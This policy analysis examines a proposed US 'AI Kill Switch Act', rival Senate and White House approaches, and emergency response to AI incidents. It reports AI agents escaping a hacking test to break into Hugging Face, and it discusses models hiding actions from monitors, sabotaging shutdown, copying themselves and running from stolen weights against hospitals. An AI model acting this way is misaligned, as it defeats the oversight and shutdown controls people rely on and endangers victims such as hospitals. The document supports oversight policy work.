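On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would require the largest developers to be able to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a simpler bill that left control of the switch entirely to the companies.

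*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says H.R. 9917 "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic. But the bill text that Lieu's office published is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, and the bill's emergency power fits neither case well.

### Which companies and models the House bill covers

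The bill would regulate "covered technology", meaning any AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. SB 1047 had the same dollar threshold. The House bill's definition of an AI system also includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously, so it may cover the programs that carry out an agent's requests. SB 1047 did not cover those programs.

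Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company becomes a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- it operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one;
- it makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

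Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill goes further than the state laws because it includes companies that build systems on another company's frontier model. She expected the revenue test to exclude almost everyone else. A hospital that uses a chatbot would have no duties under the bill, but a cloud company that earned $500 million by reselling another firm's model might.

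The revenue test also excludes some companies that could be dangerous. A start-up could spend a billion dollars training a model and have no obligations under the bill until the year after its sales reached $500 million. Even an established developer could argue that "such technology" means a single model, and that a new model had no revenue the year before its release. On that reading, the bill would not have covered Anthropic's Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026. The more natural reading is that revenue from all of a company's frontier models is combined, but the text is ambiguous.

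The Secretary could settle this question when revising both definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect important networks, and would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national security risks, and how companies make their models' weights available. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt.

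### The four required abilities

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical means to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking a serious incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms;
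- shut the model down.

The first two abilities already amount to taking a product offline, so "shut down" presumably means something more, such as locking away the weights. The Secretary would have to decide what the term covers.

The Secretary would also have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure and whether to require a graduated response, with steps such as slowing a model or disabling one capability matched to how severe and immediate a risk is. A graduated response is a clear improvement on SB 1047, which specified only the most drastic step. The sponsors wrote in their press release that the bill would "authorize and establish" the graduated framework, but the text would only require the Secretary to consider it.

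The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not require companies to test their switches, hold drills, or make the switches inaccessible to the model. The Secretary's rule could add these requirements, but 90 days is very little time for an agency to write a technical regulation. PHMSA's rule on pipeline valves came more than eleven years after San Bruno. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a model would be due after 180 days, so companies might have to comply with the binding rule for three months before seeing the government's advice on how to do it.

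### What counts as an incident

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The term covers four kinds of event, provided that they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses):

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
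- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two have no minimum level of harm. The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a model changing its own safety restrictions without permission, gaining access to its own weights, or ignoring an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. A coding agent that quietly worked around a restriction on a bank's servers might qualify even if it did no damage. Unlike SB 53, the House bill does not limit reports of deception to cases that show a greater risk of catastrophe, so CISA could receive so many reports of minor misbehaviour that it has trouble finding the serious cases.

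The bill is much less sensitive to misuse by people. If a criminal persuades a model to help attack a power company, the criminal is arguably the model's operator and fully intends the result, so it is unclear whether the attack is a covered incident. Even if it can be one, it may have to cause 10 deaths or $100 million in damage first. For misuse, the bill relies mainly on the company's ability to suspend accounts.

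The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Companies may be more candid in confidential reports, but other companies would learn less from them. Anthropic found its own intrusions in July because OpenAI had publicly disclosed one, and the House bill would not require CISA to pass such a warning on to other companies.

### How an emergency order would work

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order the company to take "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The order could require any of the four required actions or something else, such as disabling one feature. The other two officials could not veto it.

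As soon as practicable, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded about its operation), tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. CISA would check compliance by audit, inspection or forensic review, which could detect a gap like the hour in June between Anthropic's announcement and the actual shutdown.

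A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense in an emergency, since a model could do a lot of harm in a week. However, the Secretary would be reviewing their own order, and could refuse the company's request by not responding within five days.

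The bill would require the Secretary to report to Congress on every order and the determination behind it. It sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons for the order.

The bill has no procedure for ending an order. An order under H.R. 9917 would have no expiry date, whereas PHMSA's emergency orders can lapse after 30 days. A company that repaired its model on the tenth day would already have missed the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration, and would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to lift the order. The company would therefore probably have to negotiate the terms of a restart privately, as Anthropic did in June.

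### What it would cost to disobey

A company that violated the bill's general requirements, for instance by having no means of shutdown, could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing before imposing either penalty, and would have to weigh its culpability, record and efforts to comply.

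Suppose a company receives a shutdown order at noon on a Monday and keeps its model running while it appeals. It petitions the Secretary at the deadline, noon on Wednesday. The Secretary takes the full five days allowed and refuses the petition at noon the following Monday, and the company then shuts the model down. It has defied the order for seven days, so the maximum penalty is 7 × $20 million, or $140 million.

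The fine would be ruinous for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. At $500 million a year, the company would take in less than $10 million over the week and owe $140 million. But a company that earned $36.5 billion a year from its models would take in $700 million that week, five times the fine. Revenue equals the fine at $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day. Above that, the fine alone might not make it cheaper to comply. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and few companies would defy a federal court.

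Another clause could weaken the penalties considerably. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty report or a monitoring tool that breaks when there is no emergency. But read literally, the clause also excuses a company whose switch fails during an emergency, as long as the company fixes it within 30 days. Since the bill requires no tests beforehand, an emergency may be the first time anyone discovers the defect.

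### Would the bill have covered the July attack?

Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* noted on the day the bill was introduced that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack apparently would not trigger the emergency power. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test.

The bill's exclusion for testing might not have applied, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. The exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Breaking into another company was arguably not part of the test, but OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reasonable case that anything the agents did in pursuit of the test's goal happened during the test. An official would have had to resolve this while the agents were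 still active.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to learn whether a model is capable of it, and a duty to report every instance would penalise the most careful companies. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would have served that purpose equally well. As drafted, the exclusion leaves a large gap in the reporting duty, because the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's intrusions into real organisations all began in tests. Congress would have to amend the bill to close the gap, because the Secretary could revise by rule only the definitions of covered companies and technologies, not the definition of an incident.

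It is also unclear how far the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. A company is a covered entity only if it offers a covered technology to others, so a developer that kept its only powerful model to itself would have no duties. OpenAI would qualify because it sells other models. Its duties would extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which probably includes an unreleased research model like the one that did most of the damage in July, if that model cost enough to train. OpenAI needed nine days to deal with the last related copy, so a duty to prepare would have been useful in that case.

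Even without the exclusion, an order could not have ended the attack quickly. The Secretary may order only "the covered entity at issue" to act, and for nine days nobody knew that the entity was OpenAI.

### The bill and the copies of one model

The table applies H.R. 9917 to the example from the first section, with openly published weights added as a last row.

| What is running | Must the developer be able to stop it? | Whom could the Secretary order to stop it after an incident? |
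|---|---|---|
| Training run | Unclear, since none of the four abilities mentions training | The developer, if an unfinished model counts as covered technology |
| Copy on the developer's own servers | Yes | The developer |
| Copy on a rented cloud | Yes | The developer, but not the cloud provider |
| Copy on a reseller's platform | Probably | The developer, and the reseller if it earns $500 million from the model |
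| Copy on a customer's hardware | Yes, on a literal reading | The developer, which may be unable to obey |
| Stolen copy | Yes, on a literal reading | Nobody who could stop it |
| Openly published weights | Yes, on a literal reading, if the developer is a covered entity | Nobody who could stop every copy |

The "literal reading" arises because the House bill lacks SB 1047's limit to copies that the developer controls. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", wherever the technology is running. A court might well read "of such covered entity" to mean copies that the company operates. If it did not, no large developer could safely publish its weights. A large developer also could not give the Defense Department a copy that the developer could not switch off, because the bill lacks SB 1047's exception for federal contracts.

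Lieu probably did not intend this. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) describes a CNBC interview in which he justified the bill by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". The Secretary would also have to consider how a company releases its weights when deciding which companies and technologies to cover. A developer that published its weights and offered no hosted service might not be covered at all. Still, the simplest fix would be to copy SB 1047's limit into the text.

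The omission of training runs is a smaller problem in practice, because a developer can easily halt its own training. SB 1047 did cover training expressly, though, and the omission matters if a company believes a model has become dangerous before it is finished. Such a model has no users to cut off, and officials might first have to prove that the company had already spent $100 million on it.

In the hospital example, where agents running on a stolen copy of a model break into a hospital's network, the Secretary could order the developer to act, but the developer cannot stop the thief. The cloud provider renting machines to the thief could, but the Secretary would have no power to order it to do so. The bill would help somewhat with tracing the attack, because the Secretary's power to subpoena documents is not limited to covered companies. Subpoenaed documents might show which cloud customer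 was running the agents. The Secretary would then have to ask the provider to cut off the customer voluntarily or look for authority in another law.

### Waiting for an incident to occur

The emergency power applies only once an incident "has occurred". In the sponsors' press release, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for empowering the government to act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the phrase "credible risk" appears only in the bill's passage on graduated responses, which concerns what companies should be equipped to do, and such a risk is not grounds for an order.

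This restriction matters less for loss of control than for misuse, because a model that conceals its actions from a monitor or interferes with a shutdown has already caused a covered incident, even if nobody has been hurt. The Secretary could then order the company to stop the model while the order would still be useful.

The restriction would probably have ruled out the June order against Anthropic, since officials were responding to a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, not an attack. But H.R. 9917 would not have limited export controls, the authority the government used for that order. A future administration that wanted to stop a model on suspicion could send another letter like the one in June and avoid the bill's reports to Congress and appeals.

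Requiring an incident protects companies from orders based on rumour or dislike. A power to act on credible risk would need its own safeguard, such as a short time limit after which the government must show its evidence.

### Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

Kennedy's bill would have required AI developers to build kill switches into their models, but it would not have let the government order a shutdown. He told senators that anyone who wanted to sell an advanced AI model in the United States would have to include a kill switch, and that the companies would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He was worried about models that improve themselves until nobody can control them.

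As Kennedy described it, the bill applied to models on sale, which would exclude a research model like the one OpenAI never intended to release. It also relied completely on the companies' judgment, so it would have left them to make decisions like OpenAI's on June 27 to let a hacking test continue after an alert.

However, leaving the switch with companies had a political advantage, since senators who distrusted the government's use of its powers in June could still vote for a kill switch. Kennedy said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the November midterms, and probably in the weeks after them.

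On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committees and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported the bill, although Kennedy saw "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a reposted Fox News report.

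Paul gave two main reasons. First, he said Congress did not yet understand the technology. He warned that acting in haste could kill innovation, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The next day he told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry from the Senate floor in one day without first hearing from the people who work in it. Second, he said an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked.

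Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

Paul was right about the procedure. SB 1047's definition of a shutdown changed considerably over the months critics had to examine it, and committee hearings tend to expose gaps like those in the House bill. His example of the doctors is weaker, because the House bill's thresholds would never require a doctor or a typical maker of medical software to build a switch. Doctors would more likely be affected if their software stopped working because someone had shut down the model it runs on. A study committee might have examined that problem, but a hearing on either bill could also do so.

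### Supporters, critics and the industry

The House bill's supporters were mostly groups that campaign for AI safety, including ControlAI, which also worked on the British amendment. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. This is correct for the United States, where SB 53 requires only that companies publish and follow their own plans. The press release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed means of shutdown. The figure suggests the idea is popular in general, but Kennedy's bill and Lieu's would both meet that requirement, and they differ on who should be in charge.

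Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. In his view, developers who can stop their agents will release products sooner and win customers in higher-stakes fields. Bhargava provides some evidence of this demand, reporting that some companies already ask their AI suppliers for similar contract rights because they cannot shut down software that runs on someone else's machines.

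Bhargava also expected opposition over cost, since building these functions is "not a simple task" and existing systems may lack them. The cost seems to depend heavily on what a company has to stop. Anthropic withdrew two products within hours in June, while OpenAI took days in July to stop a family of internal research models.

Others doubted that a switch would work when needed. Semafor noted that capable models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have seen models try all three. The House bill makes such behaviour a reportable incident but does not require companies to design switches that withstand it.

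DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raised a different objection, that the government would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. The company would carry out the order, and CISA would check afterwards. Unlike the British amendment, the bill does not let officials enter a building and turn the machines off themselves. This limit is probably wise for a developer's own systems, which outsiders could easily damage, but it leaves the government with only fines and lawsuits if a company refuses.

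The bill also conflicted with the administration's diplomacy. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters had reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a Politico article reposted on the congressman's site. Foreign governments had become wary after the June order. H.R. 9917 would write into law an American power to switch off models used around the world. It would state when officials could use that power, but would not require them to warn or consult an allied government whose hospitals depended on the model.

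The leading developers called for restraint in general terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on September 12 that the industry must slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). These statements concerned the pace of development and did not commit anyone to a shutdown duty or to obeying an official's order. According to Anadolu Ajansı, an Anthropic co-founder said that an emergency off button could become mandatory, but this was a prediction, not an endorsement of either bill.

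### The White House accord

On September 29, thirteen days after the Senate blocked Kennedy's bill, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which does not mention halting an AI system. The accord could have included a shutdown promise with little burden on the signatories. They could have agreed to maintain the House bill's four abilities, to test them once a year or to give the government a contact it could reach at night. None of these promises would have required Congress to act or given an official the power to issue orders, which was the most contentious part of Lieu's bill. Internal controls may make an emergency less likely, and an auditor may notice that a company has no shutdown procedure, but the accord contains no standard for auditing one.

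Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described the president two weeks earlier as still opposed to regulation, and the voluntary approach suited him. It also left the government in the same position as in June. The accord included no procedure for stopping a model, and export controls were still the only tool anyone had tried.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

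As of early December 2026, no federal law required a developer to be able to shut down a model, and none expressly gave an official the power to order a shutdown.

| Proposal | Shutdown duty | Order power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Yes | Yes, after an incident | Introduced July 23; its sponsor wanted it passed before January |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Yes | No | Blocked September 16 |
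| White House accord | No | No | Signed September 29; voluntary |

Other bills dealt with related subjects. Moran had introduced one in June on reporting AI incidents, and six lawmakers proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and labour. Members of both parties told the Associated Press in September that no legislation would advance. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as quoted by Stanciuc.

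The midterm elections improved the House bill's prospects somewhat. Democrats won both chambers, and Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

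A new Congress would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to enact a bill. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. She thought he might reconsider on AI because it has support in both parties. Steinhauser told her he hoped Democrats would take up the AI Kill Switch Act in 2027. Reintroducing the bill would let its sponsors rewrite the testing exclusion with the July attack in mind.

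## Shutdown duties measured against the work of a lead responder

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier AI developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the government order them to do so. Even then, there would be no lead responder in charge of other emergency work, such as tracing an attack, warning the next victims and keeping hospitals open.

### The jobs of a lead responder

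A lead responder has at least eight jobs. The table shows how much of each job a shutdown duty or a power to order a shutdown would cover by itself.

| Job | Shutdown duty | Shutdown order power |
|---|---|---|
| Connect reports from several firms | No | No |
| Decide that there is an emergency | The developer decides | An official decides, often on evidence from firms |
| Direct parties that do not own the model | No | Only those the law names |
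| Protect victims and the services that depend on the model | Only by stopping the model | Only by stopping the model, which may also harm them |
| Preserve evidence | No | Only if orders can require it, and only from the firm that receives the order |
| Deal with other governments | No | No |
| Inform the public | No | No |
| Permit a restart | The developer decides | An official decides, by lifting the order |

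Connecting reports has to come early because most of the other jobs depend on knowing where the activity comes from. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence for days without knowing that the two parts belonged together. Several laws now require developers to report incidents to officials, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that these laws assume a recipient that can "attribute, contain, and remediate" the problem. A developer also cannot report a theft of its weights that it does not know about. In such cases the first useful report will probably come from a victim.

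An official with the power to order a shutdown can decide whether there is an emergency, but may still depend on the developer's evidence. Perez notes that developers design and interpret the tests of their own models, control much of what outsiders can examine, and have strong reasons to keep the models running. In June, the complaint about Fable 5 came from another company, and the government published no assessment of its own.

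Officials and companies could make some of these decisions in advance, but only for dangers that somebody had foreseen. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by a preset amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A cloud provider could similarly cut off any agent that began copying model weights to an outside machine.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a test of whether a government can direct everyone involved. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud machines today, officials should already know who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom to consult and which legal powers they could use to stop it. The House bill would let officials give orders to the developer, which would no longer control the copy, but not to the cloud provider.

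Victims need help that no developer can give. A hospital that has disconnected its network needs someone to divert ambulances and a safe way to look up prescriptions. If the hospital's own software runs on the model, a shutdown order may add to its problems. The hospital's logs and the memory of any rented machine that the attacker is using are important evidence, but the House bill would require a developer to preserve only its own weights and operating data.

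Restarting a model may be the hardest decision to leave to one company. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes its cause. If containment is lifted before the cause is removed, the incident can begin again. A hostile AI system might have left dormant copies on other machines, and a developer can check only the machines it has access to. Gruetzemacher also considers more drastic containment, such as dividing national networks or cutting off electricity. Only governments could order these measures, which could themselves do enormous harm.

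A pilot exercise by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that governments need both coordination and the ability to stop a model. The team imagined 28 AI crises, listed 65 abilities that a government might need, and rated 13 of them. Getting institutions to work together was among the most widely useful, but it would have been decisive in only 4 percent of the crises. Containing a model that was already in use would have been decisive in 32 percent, the highest share. In some loss-of-control crises, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable. The researchers did the ratings themselves and put little weight on the exact rankings.

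### The first 24 hours of an attack on two hospitals

Suppose the hospital attack in the first section's example begins at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A thief is running a stolen copy of the model at a domestic cloud provider, using an account hijacked from a small business, and the developer does not know about the theft. The agents also break into a second hospital, whose note-taking software runs on the same model through a reseller.

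The table compares two versions of the next 24 hours. In both, the law requires developers to be able to shut down their models within minutes. The second also has a public lead with an emergency desk open all night, technical staff, and legal authority over cloud providers as well as developers. The times are invented, and both versions assume that people do their jobs competently.

| Time | Shutdown duty alone | Shutdown duty and a public lead |
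|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | Staff at the first hospital notice strange traffic and disconnect the affected machines. | The same. |
| 3 a.m. | The first hospital calls a security firm. The second hospital finds an intruder and calls a different firm. | Both hospitals also call the emergency desk. Its staff find the same internet addresses in both reports and warn other hospitals. |
| 6 a.m. | The first security firm suspects an AI agent and contacts three developers, which start searching their records. | The lead orders the cloud provider that owns the addresses to disconnect the suspect machines and preserve their memory. |
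| 8 a.m. | Two developers find nothing. The third, whose model the thief stole, finds some odd but harmless activity and shuts the model down as a precaution. The second hospital loses its note-taking software, and the attack continues. | The provider has disconnected the machines and the attack has stopped. No developer has shut anything down. |
| Noon | The developer sees that the shutdown has not helped and restarts its model. | The provider and the developer examine the files on the machines. The developer recognises its own weights and learns of the theft. |
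| 6 p.m. | The second security firm reports the addresses to the cloud provider, which suspends the account. The thief starts again with a provider abroad. | The thief starts again with a provider abroad. The lead sends hospitals the new addresses to block and asks the other country's government for help. |
| 2 a.m. Sunday | The developer still does not know about the theft, and nobody has warned other hospitals. | The stolen copy is still running abroad. The two hospitals are reconnecting their systems in stages. |

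The developer's shutdown switch does not help in either version, because the stolen copy never runs on machines the developer controls. The public lead ends the first attack ten hours sooner, mainly because both hospitals call the same number and the lead can give orders to the cloud provider.

The case for a public lead is weaker under other assumptions. If the thief had used a foreign provider from the start, the lead could have warned hospitals and asked for help, but could not have ordered the provider to act. If the agents had been running on the developer's own servers, the precautionary shutdown at 8 a.m. would have ended the attack without any official's involvement. A frightened or poorly informed lead might also have ordered all three developers to shut down at 6 a.m., cutting off millions of people with no benefit.

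### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of past incidents gives a rough idea of how often the problem is a missing switch. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez then resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

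| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company stopped the system, for example by withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order stopped it | 58 |
| A court stopped it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it | 32 |
| Nobody stopped it, although someone could have | 340 |
| Nobody stopped it, because the legal authority was missing | 506 |
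| Nobody stopped it, because the technology was missing | 126 |

The first five rows add up to 241 stopped systems, about a fifth of the total. A later patch, apology or lawsuit did not count as a stop. Companies, including platforms and cloud providers, made 110 of the stops. Microsoft, for instance, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day after it began producing racist messages. Public authorities made another 99. California's motor vehicle department, for example, suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. Built-in cut-offs, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, were the least common.

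Nobody stopped the system in the other 972 incidents, though Perez's study classed none of them as impossible to stop in principle. In 632 of them, a stop was possible but did not happen because either the legal authority (506) or the technology (126) was missing. COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but the courts that heard challenges to it let its use continue, and no other body stopped it.

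A shutdown duty targets missing technology, which accounts for only 13 percent of the incidents that nobody stopped. A power to order shutdowns might have helped in some of the 506 cases of missing authority. It isn't clear that either would have helped in the 340 cases where someone could already have stopped the system and didn't, as happened at OpenAI in June.

The pattern reverses for agents, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was the missing element in 87 percent of non-agent cases but only 14 percent of agent cases. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent cases. Physical harms followed the same pattern as agents, with legal authority missing in only 20 percent of cases. Perez concludes that agents need shutdown duties as well as order powers.

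The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Of the 30 agent cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. "Missing technology" may also mean something other than an off switch. Perez's examples include a Tesla driver who died in 2016 because the car's cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. A law requiring a shutdown capability would not have helped the car detect the lorry.

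In 80 percent of incidents, the two language models agreed about what had stopped the system, but they agreed about whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. They were even less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five. There is no agreement figure for the distinction between missing authority and missing technology.

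That distinction also depends on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content as cases of missing legal authority, although reliable technical screening for such content does not exist either. Classifying them differently would have moved many cases from the 506 to the 126. The database also relies on public reports, so it probably omits many harms that someone prevented quietly.

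### What Perez would change

Perez proposes filling both gaps. Companies would have to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at every point where someone can interrupt it, and stop the system when ordered. Those points include the model, the connections to outside tools, the servers that run the model and the agent's program, the chips and the power supply. Before a system is released, all the companies needed to stop it would have to agree on a binding plan.

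An emergency power over infrastructure would support this duty. The agency that oversees a system could order cloud providers, model-hosting services and the companies that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a specified activity, if this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The order would have to:

- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
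- state the conditions for a restart and who may certify that the company has met them.

Affected companies could seek prompt review. This is a better design than the House bill's open-ended power over developers. In the hospital example, an official could use the emergency power to cut off the stolen copy at a domestic provider, but only if someone had already traced the attack. Perez also gives the power to whichever agency oversees the system, and at 6 a.m. nobody knows which system is responsible. The proposal needs a lead responder to be fully useful.

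Perez recognises that coordinating so many companies would be difficult. An authority with power over every point would have to keep in contact with each one, put the interruptions in the right order and confirm that they had worked. Every additional switch would also give an impostor another chance to issue a false command. Perez would therefore require each recipient to verify, by means the agent could not influence, who had sent an order and whether the sender had the authority to give it.

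Perez discusses a chip control that would work without tracing the attack. Chips with this control would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation, so a thief running a stolen model on them would eventually lose the use of them. However, the thief could avoid the control by using ordinary chips, and whoever issued the renewals would have great power over every legitimate user.

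Other proposals would give officials better evidence. An organisation that uses a high-risk system in the EU must report a serious incident to the supplier first and then to the regulator. Perez proposes that it report to both at the same time and that the regulator be required to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings.

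Perez also plans for shutdowns that fail or cause harm. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. Some actions by agents would take effect only after a delay, so a person could cancel a transfer or recover a deleted file. These measures would help a hospital even if nobody found the stolen copy.

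### Firms or officials in charge

A lead responder does not have to approve every step, so firms can still act on their own systems faster than officials could. As in an oil spill, the law can require the company to act at once while an official organises everyone else. The hospital staff in the example disconnected their machines without waiting for the emergency desk.

Firms also know more about their models and have access that officials lack. Only the developer can search its own records or repair the model, and Perez notes that regulators are just beginning to learn how to evaluate models. This is a good reason to give the developer's engineers a central role in any technical work, but a weaker reason to put the developer in charge, because it may know nothing about the hospital's network or the cloud provider's customers.

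Governments may not have enough experts to lead a response. The House bill would route its orders through CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June 2026, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon runs a programme that places technical experts in government, so it has an interest in publicising the shortage. But Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had reported similar fears among former officials and industry leaders.

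A government can hire more people, and the White House has ordered the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts for national security work. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical specialists. Even so, models in the institute's own tests deceived outsiders last summer, but no developer has a perfect record either.

The risk of political abuse is a harder objection to answer. Critics of the June order against Anthropic suspected that officials had singled out a company they disliked, and a permanent lead responder would have more opportunities to do the same. Safeguards like those Perez proposes would reduce the risk. Lawmakers could also let the lead responder collect reports, warn victims and organise help, but leave decisions on compulsory shutdowns to a different official or a judge. Leaving the role vacant offers little protection, since the government issued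 the June order without a lead responder.

One reason to have a public lead is that developers have a conflict of interest, since a shutdown costs them money. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in July, so companies do sometimes report against their own interests, but they chose when to disclose and how far to investigate. Governments have conflicts too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies they depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. A public lead would therefore need some independence from the officials who buy or promote AI.

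Incidents that involve more than one company are another reason to have a lead responder. Companies can cooperate voluntarily, as Perez recalls they did against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. The organisation that coordinates internet domain names brought together antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers. One participant said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". Voluntary cooperation may be enough when everyone wants the same result, but it is less reliable when one company must switch off a profitable product or admit that its model is responsible.

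A government body is also the only obvious candidate to lead the response when no firm controls the copy, as with stolen or openly published weights. Officials can't control every copy and have little power over machines abroad, but they can order domestic providers to act, warn potential victims and ask another government for help, whereas a developer can mostly only make requests.

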